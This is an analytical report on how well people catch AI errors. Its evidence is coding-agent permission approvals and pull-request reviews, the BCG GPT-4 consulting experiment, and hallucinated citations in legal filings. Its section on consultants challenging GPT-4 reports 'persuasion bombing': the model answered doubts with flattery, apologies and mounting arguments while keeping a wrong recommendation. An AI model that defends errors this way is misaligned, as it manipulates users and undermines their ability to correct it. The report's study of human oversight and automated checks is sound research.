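A 97% approval rate is not enough to tell whether users are careless, because most commands are routine and the 3% that users refuse could include nearly all of the dangerous ones or hardly any.

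For an experiment arranged by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of 86%. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in the session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

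The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have been less careful than at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over the session compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify auto mode, a setting in which an automated check takes over from the user and blocks risky actions. The check stopped 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests wear people down, but he notes that the other 11% would still have gone ahead. I would not take 86% as the miss rate for ordinary users, but the gap between people and the automated check is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

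People pay more attention to plans. In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code's request to begin work after planning made up only 0.1% of its actions but came immediately before 14.7% of the interruptions. A plan is short, in ordinary language, and about what the user wants, which she knows well. She may reject it because she has thought of something better, so the 39% is not a rate of caught errors either.

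Many users stop approving the agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code users, summarised in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. But if an agent never asks for approval, interrupting is the only way to stop it mid-task, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean they are paying closer attention.

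Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that manual approval is the default, so the rise in automatic approval may also be partly due to users changing the setting to suit preferences they always had. The people who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who trusted the agent most to begin with.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Unless these users choose otherwise, software now makes most decisions about single actions, leaving users to check the code itself.

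### Why merging is a different act

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which the program's maintainers can merge, or add to the program. Maintainers merge most agent-written pull requests, but the rate varies a lot between studies. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites a rate of 83.8% for 567 pull requests from Claude Code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) divides each project's development into quarters and finds that the merge rate for agents peaks at 68.2% in the third, while the rate for people stays around 85%.

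*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) appears to find the opposite, but only when all repositories are pooled. It covers code that sets up servers and networks, and includes 27,842 pull requests written by agents whose use the submitters had not disclosed. Maintainers merged 87.4% of these, compared with 78.9% of human ones, even though the agents' pull requests had a median of 302 lines against 71. Within the same repository, maintainers merged the agents' work 4 percentage points less often. The likely reason for the difference is that people use agents more in repositories that merge nearly everything, such as those where one person approves her own work. If so, the overall rate depends more on where people use agents than on how good the code is.

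Merge rates depend heavily on who has the power to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests that the same maintainers reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. Maintainers then merged 95% of the approved agent pull requests and 96% of the approved human ones. Human authors could also merge their own work without approval, and in one project, Airbyte, they usually did.

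| Airbyte | Human pull requests | Agent pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 162 | 169 |
| Approved by a third party | 17 (10%) | 72 (43%) |
| Merged | 152 (94%) | 71 (42%) |

Airbyte's maintainers seem to trust people more than twice as much as agents, judging by merges, but the agents' work did four times as well on outside approval. Neither comparison shows whose code had fewer errors.

A programmer usually decides alone, within seconds, whether to accept a completion, and she loses almost nothing by rejecting it. An agent's code reaches a pull request only if somebody thinks it is worth submitting. It may then go through automated tests and several rounds of revision, so the merged version can differ from the one the agent proposed. Much of the rejection happens before the merge decision, so a merge rate of 80% doesn't mean that people accept agents' code more readily than completions,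 which they accept 30% of the time.

A closed pull request does not necessarily mean that a reviewer found a mistake. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study in which most rejected agent pull requests were abandoned by reviewers, were duplicates, or failed builds or tests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites another study, in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. It also cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no record of human review.

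Even merged pull requests often show little sign of discussion. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 of them and found that 79.1% had neither a visible exchange of feedback nor any changes by a reviewer. Reviewers had given feedback or changed the code in 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot, but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Carelessness among Codex users is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A developer may well review and correct the agent's work in a separate window before opening the pull request, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

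### Did agents make reviewers complacent?

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. If agents have this effect on programmers, reviews should become less thorough after a project starts using them. Awan (2026) tested this in a study for the October 2026 ESEM conference on empirical software engineering. The study followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after the repositories started using agents, with 11 measures of coding effort, testing and review. The data came from AIDev, a collection of more than 456,000 agent pull requests introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025).

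Reviews did become faster, less detailed and more permissive. A simple before-and-after study would have stopped there and blamed the agents. Awan also had a control group of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, and used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of agents = change among developers with agents − change among developers without them

Reviews changed in roughly the same way in the control projects as in the projects with agents, so Awan attributes the changes to wider shifts in software development. Suppose the share of reviews without any comments rose from 40% to 55% in both groups. The estimated effect of agents would then be zero.

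The only large effect Awan attributes to agents is that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Testing improved a little on all three measures, and coding effort stayed about the same. Awan concludes that developers did not reduce their effort, but the longer descriptions are weak evidence for this because an AI system can write a long description in seconds.

The result counts against the claim that adopting agents made reviewers careless, but AI tools in general may still have done so. Developers in the control group may have used completions or chat assistants. Some of their projects may also have received agent-written code without anyone knowing, since the infrastructure study found many undisclosed agent pull requests. If AI tools had made programmers in both groups less thorough, the method would have found no difference between them. The 11 measures also describe how people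 worked, and a faster review does not necessarily miss more errors.

Other evidence on reviews counts against complacency. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect worse code as much as greater care, but they would be unexpected if reviewers had stopped checking.

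Complacency explains how people handle permission requests much better than how they review pull requests. Permission requests are frequent, tedious to read and nearly always harmless. The testers who had seen the most of them caught the fewest dangerous commands. Pull requests arrive less often and usually have a colleague's name on them, so a programmer who clicks through permission requests may well read pull requests properly.

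### Flaws in the code that people keep

Baumann and colleagues looked for security flaws in committed code with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns. One such pattern is a database query that an attacker could alter by typing into a form. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after a commit and counted the new warnings.

| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
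|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Person and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, more than 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced almost four times as many warnings per line as human-only ones, but the rate was still low. At 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, a programmer who made 70-line commits would introduce a warning about once every 30 commits.

The comparison with human code may also exaggerate the difference. The rate for all commits is 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools all the lines, vibe-coded commits account for at most about 6% of them, even allowing for rounding, although vibe coding makes up 41% of sessions. Some of the other commits would then have to be very large. If they contain data files or copied libraries, which add many lines and few new warnings, they would lower the human-only rate even if the code people wrote was no safer.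 The small difference between human-only and mixed commits is another reason not to attribute the higher rate in vibe-coded commits to the agent alone. The kind of software the programmer was building and how closely she checked it could matter just as much.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) applies the same before-and-after method to commits by five AI assistants in more than 6,000 repositories, and extends it to faulty logic and hard-to-maintain code. It identifies AI-written commits from the labels the tools leave in a project's history. These labels make the attribution reliable, but the method misses AI-written code that programmers pasted in or committed under their own names. They may have checked that code more or less carefully than the labelled code.

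The evidence on the quality of AI-assisted code is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which later developers found code that people had written with AI no harder to extend than code written without it. Strict review may also remove most of the flaws. Becker and colleagues say that merged pull requests in the METR trial's projects rarely contained mistakes, because those projects had very high standards.

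To calculate a miss rate for agent-written code, researchers would also need to know how many flaws people removed before committing it. Code committed in the vibe-coding sessions had 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines. Users would have let through 94% of the warnings if agents had produced 0.5 per 1,000 lines, but 9% if agents had produced five.

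## What do consultants do when the AI's answer is wrong?

Studies of everyday programming rarely establish which AI suggestions were wrong. An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, came closer by using a task designed so that GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. A control group did the same task without AI. Most consultants with GPT-4 still reached the right answer, but a smaller share did so than in the control group.

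### The design

Dell’Acqua and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, and published the final version in *Organization Science* in 2026. The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. Each began with a task without AI, which gave a baseline for their skill. They then did a similar task under one of three conditions, which the researchers assigned at random:

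- no AI
- GPT-4, through a chat platform that recorded every prompt and reply
- GPT-4 plus a prompting overview, a set of videos and documents on how to use the tool effectively

The researchers also split the consultants between two kinds of work. One group of 385 developed a new shoe for a neglected market, answering up to 18 questions that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. The other 373 advised a chief executive on which brand to invest in. Nobody did both, so we can't tell whether the people GPT-4 helped most with the shoe would also have been the ones it misled about the brands.

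The participants had good reason to try hard. Honest effort counted towards their annual bonus, but the bottom 5% lost that credit, and supervisors heard about the top 20%. BCG does not reward finishing early, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that the results may differ in jobs that reward speed, such as customer service with targets for call times.

GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on the shoe task. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview. AI users also completed 12.2% more of the questions and worked 25.1% faster.

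Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain the contrast between the two arms with the idea of a jagged technological frontier, a boundary around the tasks that GPT-4 does well. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of it, and she can't easily tell which is which, so she can't rely on how hard a task seems when deciding whether to hand it over. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that a model with good average accuracy can still be hard to use productively if people can't infer where it is reliable.

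The researchers' preregistered plan did not include the idea of a jagged frontier. The experiment illustrates the idea well, but it has only one task outside the frontier, so it can't show how jagged the frontier is.

### A case built to mislead GPT-4

The case concerns Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write the chief executive a memo of 500 to 750 words. The memo had to recommend one brand to invest in for revenue growth, give reasons and suggest ways to improve the brand.

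The spreadsheet looks complete, but the interviews contain details that change how to read it, and a consultant who overlooks them is likely to pick the wrong brand. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given the interviews too, so pasting everything into the chat wasn't enough. The consultant had to notice the relevant remarks herself or guide GPT-4 towards them.

Because the researchers chose this task to make the model fail, the result doesn't show how often AI makes consultants worse at their jobs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report in their 2023 working paper that it was difficult to design a task on which skilled people would consistently beat GPT-4. If one in ten of a consultant's tasks were like the brand case, the average drop in accuracy of 19 percentage points would mean about two fewer right answers in every 100 tasks, and AI would probably help her with many of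 the others. But researchers need a task that the AI gets wrong to find out whether people notice errors, which is why others plant errors in AI output.

### Fewer right answers in better memos

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 109 (84.5%) | 84 (70.6%) | 75 (60%) |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
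| Average coherence score, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Of the 244 consultants with GPT-4, 159 (65%) chose the right brand, compared with 84.5% of the control group. The abstract of the published article describes AI users as 19% less likely to be right, but the gap is about 19 percentage points, a relative drop of about 23%.

A random pick among the brands would be right a third of the time, so the AI users did much better than chance on a task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Many of them must have recognized that its recommendation was wrong, guided it to a better one or never asked for one.

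Consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview finished 18% sooner than the control group, and those who had both finished 30% sooner. The group without the overview was also somewhat faster on the baseline task, and adjusting for this and for their backgrounds reduces their time saving from almost seven minutes to less than five. GPT-4 can draft a memo in seconds, so a consultant using it could have finished sooner while spending just as long on the interviews. The shorter times therefore don't prove that AI users were careless.

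Graders who didn't know which brand was the right answer scored each memo for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Memos by AI users scored higher whether or not they recommended the right brand.

| Approximate coherence score | Right brand | Wrong brand |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 plus overview | 7.4 | 6.8 |

These figures come from adding the estimated effects of GPT-4 to the control group's averages. The estimates for wrong memos are imprecise because only 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand, but a typical wrong memo written with GPT-4 seems to have scored higher than a typical right memo written without it. A partner who judged the memos by the quality of their arguments would have been more likely to approve the wrong advice.

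The participants were early in their careers, and more experienced managers might have done better. Experience may help with the case itself, since consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than their longer-serving colleagues. But that figure combines all three conditions, so it doesn't show whether experience protects people from GPT-4's mistakes. Senior managers who know the business better might still skim the interviews.

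### Why the loss is not a miss rate

We can also express the drop as a share of the consultants who would have been right on their own:

net loss = (share right without AI − share right with AI) ÷ share right without AI

The net loss is about 16% (13.9 ÷ 84.5) for GPT-4 without the overview and about 29% (24.5 ÷ 84.5) with it. Nobody recorded what the AI users would have answered alone, but the control group is a fair guide because the researchers assigned the conditions at random. The 16% figure has a wide margin of error, since the drop of 13.9 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 24.

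The loss is a net figure, because GPT-4 may have helped some consultants while misleading others. Of 1,000 consultants like these, 845 would have been right without AI, and 706 would have been right with GPT-4 but no overview. GPT-4 would therefore have misled between 139 of the 845 (16%), if it helped none of the other 155 reach the right answer, and 294 (35%), if it helped all of them. For consultants with the overview, the range is 29% to 47%. The true share is probably near the lower end of each range because GPT-4 tended to favour the wrong brand, but it could have helped a consultant who had misread the spreadsheet or didn't know where to start.

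To calculate a miss rate, we would need to know how many people received a wrong recommendation from GPT-4. Almost all the participants with access (97.6%, across both arms) used GPT-4 at least once, but some used it only to look up a formula or polish their prose. Of the 119 consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview, 35 chose the wrong brand. Assuming that wrong recommendations from GPT-4 caused all 35 errors, the miss rate was 29% if all 119 consultants received one, or 58% if only 60 did.

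A miss rate also counts people who accepted the wrong brand but would have chosen it anyway. The net loss leaves them out, so it is closer to a measure of over-reliance. The platform recorded every prompt and reply, so the researchers could in principle calculate a miss rate by checking which consultants received a wrong recommendation and what they then submitted.

### Why did training make things worse?

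The prompting overview slightly improved the quality of the work on the shoe but reduced accuracy on the brand case. Consultants who received it were right on the brand case 60% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who had only GPT-4. They also finished almost five minutes sooner and wrote more coherent memos.

The evidence that the overview reduced accuracy is only suggestive. If the overview had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a drop in accuracy of about 22 percentage points to a very small gain. It is safer to conclude that the overview did not protect people against GPT-4's error.

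The training may have increased consultants' trust in GPT-4. It may also have taught them to get more finished answers from the model, leaving them less reason to go back to the interviews. Either explanation would fit the shorter times and better-written memos. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how the training changed what consultants asked GPT-4 for and whether they did any of the analysis themselves.

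### How much did consultants copy?

In the 2023 working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured copying with their retainment score. For each answer a consultant submitted, they found the most similar reply GPT-4 had given her at any point in the session. They then calculated the restricted Damerau-Levenshtein distance between the two texts, which is the fewest edits needed to turn one into the other. An edit could delete, insert or replace a character, or swap two neighbouring ones.

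retainment = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

A score of 1 means that the consultant submitted GPT-4's reply unchanged, and 0 means that nothing matched. If both texts had 400 characters and differed by 52 edits, roughly the effect of changing nine words, the score would be 0.87.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues averaged each consultant's scores across their answers. The most common average was about 0.87, and they conclude that these consultants were essentially copying and pasting. The pattern was more extreme among those who received the prompting overview.

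Retainment falls when a consultant adds her own text, unlike the measure Liang and colleagues used for code completions. If she keeps all 500 characters of a reply and adds 500 of her own, 100% of the original remains by their measure, but retainment is only 0.5. Retainment also falls if she combines several replies, because it compares her answer with only one of them. The researchers therefore call it a conservative measure.

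Retainment can also overstate how much of the thinking came from GPT-4. If a consultant writes a paragraph herself, asks GPT-4 to correct the grammar and submits the result, her answer will match the reply almost perfectly. She would also get a high score if she rejected five drafts and pasted in the sixth. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that high retainment could mean either that consultants prompted skilfully or that they gave up their own judgement, and that the researchers can't tell which.

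The study measured retainment only in the shoe arm, where GPT-4 did well. The working paper mentions the score when discussing people who blindly adopted GPT-4's output and did badly, but gives no retainment figures for the brand case. We therefore can't tell from this measure whether people who copied more were more likely to recommend the wrong brand.

In the shoe arm, copying went with better results. The fitted relationship was:

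average score = 7.55 + 1.21 × average retainment

A consultant with a retainment of 0.9 would therefore be expected to score about half a point more than one with 0.5. This is a correlation, since the consultants chose how much to copy, and it may partly reflect who did the grading. In the working paper, AI users averaged less than 6 out of 10 from human graders and about 8.5 from GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a grader. A line that starts at 7.55 fits GPT-4's grades much better than the human ones. If the scores did come from GPT-4, some of the apparent benefit of copying could be due to GPT-4 giving higher grades to its own style of writing.

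Heavy use of GPT-4 had a drawback that individual grades don't measure. Ideas for new shoes were more alike among consultants with GPT-4 than among those without it. They were most alike when the researchers gave the question directly to ChatGPT in 100 separate sessions.

### Three ways of working

Two follow-up studies looked at what the 244 consultants with GPT-4 did during the brand case. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three styles based on their chat records.

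| Style | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Used GPT-4 at every stage, questioning its replies and asking for changes |
| Centaurs | 14% | Did the core analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for specific jobs |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over the whole task and made few or no changes |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into a single prompt. The institute reports that 44% of self-automators submitted the result unchanged, which comes to about 12% of all the consultants with GPT-4.

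Centaurs chose the right brand most often, but Candelon and colleagues don't give the percentages, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The group contained only about 34 people. If centaurs' true accuracy were 75%, a group that small could easily score between 60% and 90%.

The consultants also chose their own style, so those who worked as centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with. A centaur who analysed the spreadsheet and interviews herself did much the same work as the control group, 84.5% of whom were right. She may never have asked GPT-4 which brand to choose, in which case she avoided a wrong recommendation rather than receiving one and catching the error.

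Self-automation, the less careful style, can't account for all the mistakes. Of the 244 consultants, 85 chose the wrong brand, but only about 66 were self-automators. Even if every self-automator had been wrong, about 19 errors would have come from consultants who worked more actively with GPT-4 or did the analysis themselves. Candelon and colleagues report that cyborgs sometimes asked GPT-4 to check its work and then accepted its confident justification of the wrong answer.

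These styles also show why acceptance rates can mislead employers. Candelon and colleagues point out that a self-automator who accepts the first draft and a cyborg who accepts the tenth may look identical in a count of accepted output. Tracking edits to the final text would not solve this, because the cyborg made her corrections earlier, in the chat.

The share of self-automators may be higher in ordinary offices. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, quotes Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, who says that the participants were unusually diligent and knew that researchers were studying them. But their client was a fictional clothing company, and consultants who could lose a real account over a bad recommendation might check more carefully.

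### When consultants challenged GPT-4

The other follow-up study examined GPT-4's replies to consultants who questioned its work. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that 72 consultants tried to validate its output, and gives a total of 4,339 prompts. If those prompts all came from the 72, each consultant wrote about 60 during a task that took around half an hour. They more likely came from all 244 consultants who had GPT-4, the number Stackpole gives for the study in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). In that case, about 30% of the consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output in the chat. Others may have checked it against the spreadsheet or interviews without saying so in the chat.

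When consultants questioned an answer, the AI often produced a longer defence of it. At first, the replies added statistics and analysis supporting the original recommendation. If a consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. After more challenges, the replies combined claims to credibility, further logical arguments and friendly language about working together. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm people and lead them to abandon their own judgement.

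Asking GPT-4 to justify its answer tended to produce more arguments from the same reading of the evidence. A consultant could easily mistake a detailed justification for a successful check, especially if its calculations were correct and the mistake lay in ignoring the interviews. This helps to explain how someone could question GPT-4 repeatedly and still submit the wrong answer. A colleague reviewing the memo might instead reread the interviews and find the remark that GPT-4 had overlooked.

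However, the study is better evidence about GPT-4's replies than about their effect on consultants. Walsh doesn't say how many people began with the right brand and changed their minds after an exchange like this. People who challenged GPT-4 may also have found the case harder or been more suspicious from the start, so comparing their accuracy with everyone else's would not isolate the effect of the replies.

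The commentator Stephen Downes also doubts that the case has a correct answer, and notes that a business student, too, might defend her approach against a professor's judgement. Strategy cases often do allow more than one defensible answer. But 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand out of three, so the evidence in the case must favour that brand fairly strongly. A consultant who recommended another brand for a good reason would still count as wrong, which might explain some of the errors in all three groups but can't easily explain why there were more errors with GPT-4.

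Downes also objects that the researchers studied a 2023 model. This objection is more serious, because companies have since changed both what their models can do and how the models respond to criticism. The replies consultants received in 2023 are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would respond to a challenge.

### What would happen with a newer model?

A current model might well choose the right brand. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. The best model scored above 87%, and one family of models improved by about 23 percentage points in two years. Fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for every leading model.

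Graders used checklists and gave partial credit, so an answer could earn points for sound calculations and sensible suggestions and still reach the wrong conclusion. The scores therefore don't show that the best models gave the right recommendation 87% of the time. The 7% also excludes questions that one model got wrong if any other leading model could answer them. A consultant normally uses one model, so she needs to know that model's own failure rate.

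Results also depend heavily on the test. Mercor's *Best AI models for consulting associates (June 2026)* (2026) reports a top score of only 66.9% on 100 consulting tasks. Mercor owns that benchmark and has a commercial interest in it, but the lower score is a reason not to conclude from one test that AI has mastered consulting analysis. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI has surpassed human experts on many well-defined tasks but that its abilities remain uneven across tasks.

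Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the brand case with a 2025 or 2026 model. The closest study is *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), which used four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, for forecasting and found similar styles of use.

| Who made the forecasts | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.5 |
| 24 "automators", who left the work to AI | 10.4 |
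| 9 "cyborgs", who worked closely with AI | 3.8 |

Unlike the consultants who used GPT-4 in the brand case, the automators still did better than people without AI. This fits the idea of a frontier, because the AI was good at these forecasts, so even uncritical use helped. The cyborgs were the only group to beat the AI on its own, whereas centaurs were the most accurate in the consulting experiment. The forecasting study had nine cyborgs and used a different kind of task, so its result isn't strong evidence against the consulting one, but it makes it harder to recommend a single style for all work.

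Repeating the original test with a newer model would require a case that the model gets wrong. If it got the brand case right, AI users would probably outperform the control group, and we would learn nothing about how they respond to its mistakes.

Fewer errors could reach clients even if consultants became worse at catching them. Suppose an older model is wrong on 30 tasks in 100 and consultants miss 30% of those errors, so nine wrong answers get through. If a newer model is wrong on seven tasks in 100 and consultants miss 60% of its errors, about four get through. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on AI may stop paying attention, a risk Dell'Acqua had earlier studied in an experiment with recruiters. A better model might well increase that risk, because a consultant who has seen it succeed on the last 50 cases has less reason to read the interviews for the next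 one.

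## How often do lawyers file AI-drafted text with errors in it?

Unlike most office work, law has a public record of AI errors that people missed, because a lawyer's brief (written argument) goes to an opponent who benefits from finding mistakes and a judge who can punish them. Courts around the world have issued more than 2,300 rulings involving such errors. These rulings are useful for seeing what goes wrong, but we can't use them to calculate what share of AI-drafted filings contain errors, because the total number of AI-drafted filings is unknown.

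The evidence below comes from experiments that graded law students' finished work, tests of how often AI tools make errors, and court rulings on errors that reached a judge. None of it comes from usage logs showing how often lawyers accept AI drafts or how much of them they keep.

### Experiments with law students

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomised trial of AI assistance with legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, they gave 60 students at the University of Minnesota four tasks that junior lawyers often do, and chose at random which tasks each student would do with GPT-4. The students first had several hours of training in using GPT-4. The graders didn't know who had used AI.

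| Task | Effect of GPT-4 on the grade (4-point scale) | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, which starts a lawsuit | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

GPT-4 saved time on every task but made little difference to quality. Where it did improve quality, the weakest students gained most. Students also correctly guessed which tasks it had helped with most, whereas the programmers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But grades reflect more than errors, so a clearly argued memo that cites an invented case could earn the same grade as a duller memo with no mistakes.

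A second trial did look at hallucinations, which are plausible AI outputs with no basis in fact, such as a made-up court case. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned upper-level law students to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, the legal research tool Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. These estimates are sensitive to the analysis, since an earlier version of the paper gave ranges of 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview.

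The earlier version also reports that o1-preview led to some hallucinations in the students' work, whereas students using Vincent produced about as many as those without AI. The comparison with the control group matters because people also get sources wrong on their own, so some of the errors in an AI-assisted brief would have been there anyway.

Vincent looks up legal sources before it answers, so it may have hallucinated less. Its sources may also have been easier for students to check. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many hallucinations each tool gave the students and how many the students submitted. Those numbers would also give a miss rate.

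Schwarcz and his colleagues then tested whether using AI weakens legal reasoning. He described the trial, which took place in the autumn of 2025, in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Second- and third-year Minnesota students worked through four stages in three hours:

1. They read a fixed set of legal materials and summarised the rules. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half worked without AI.
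2. They answered multiple-choice questions about the materials without AI.
3. They wrote a memo applying the rules to a new situation, again without AI.
4. They all had about 20 minutes to revise the memo with AI.

Students who had used AI in the first stage wrote better memos in the third, although the researchers had expected worse ones because these students would have thought less about the materials. They had also produced better summaries, and the difference in memos disappeared once the researchers accounted for summary quality. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped them understand the rules. However, their instructions were to read the materials, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions. The result is therefore encouraging about careful use, but offers little reassurance about lawyers who paste in summaries without reading them.

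The last stage is more worrying because the stronger memos got worse after students revised them with AI, although the weaker ones improved. Schwarcz suspects that tired students let the AI make precise wording vaguer. This is plausible, but all the students revised with AI, so we can't tell from the trial how the memos would have changed without it. Some of the pattern could also be chance, since a memo that gets an unusually generous grade the first time will tend to get a lower one the second time.

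Students are an imperfect stand-in for lawyers. They know less law and have no client to lose, but they had training and instructions that a busy lawyer may not have.

### How often do the tools invent or misstate the law?

Legal publishers sell research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for relevant documents, then gives them to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, promoted this method as a way to avoid hallucinations.

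In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked three of these tools more than 200 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, compared with 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI avoided many errors by giving incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

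Software that searches a database can still make errors, because it may retrieve a document that resembles the question but comes from the wrong state or period. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case it relied on was real, so a lawyer who checked only that it existed would have missed the mistake.

These figures are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* advises caution because the researchers seem to have tested older versions of the products. Newer versions haven't eliminated the problem, although the two cases below are too few to estimate a rate. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief whose author had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes another filer, in a case that a federal court reviewed that October, who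 admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

In a more recent test of ordinary chatbots, *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o (2024) but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 (late 2025). Models have improved a great deal since then, so the rate may be different for the ones lawyers use now.

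These percentages look much lower than those for the legal research tools, but they measure something narrower. Liu and colleagues count individual citations, and only those that lead to no real case or to a case with a different name. Even a low rate per citation can spoil many documents. If a brief has ten citations and each has the same independent chance of being invented, then:

chance of at least one invented citation = 1 − (1 − rate per citation)^10

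At GPT-4o's error rate, about 12% of briefs with ten citations would contain at least one error. At GPT-5.1's rate, 49% would. Ten citations is a realistic number, since the models in the test averaged about 11 per document. Real errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make the share of affected briefs lower.

AI-drafted briefs can also contain mistakes that citation checks don't catch but that could still lose the case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) summarises a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client had no need to give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

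### What courts have caught

The main public record of errors in filings is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the researcher Damien Charlotin began in April 2025. It includes rulings in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It excludes mere accusations and isn't meant to cover every fake citation or every use of AI.

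The database grew from 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) to 1,455 a year later. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Growth has slowed recently.

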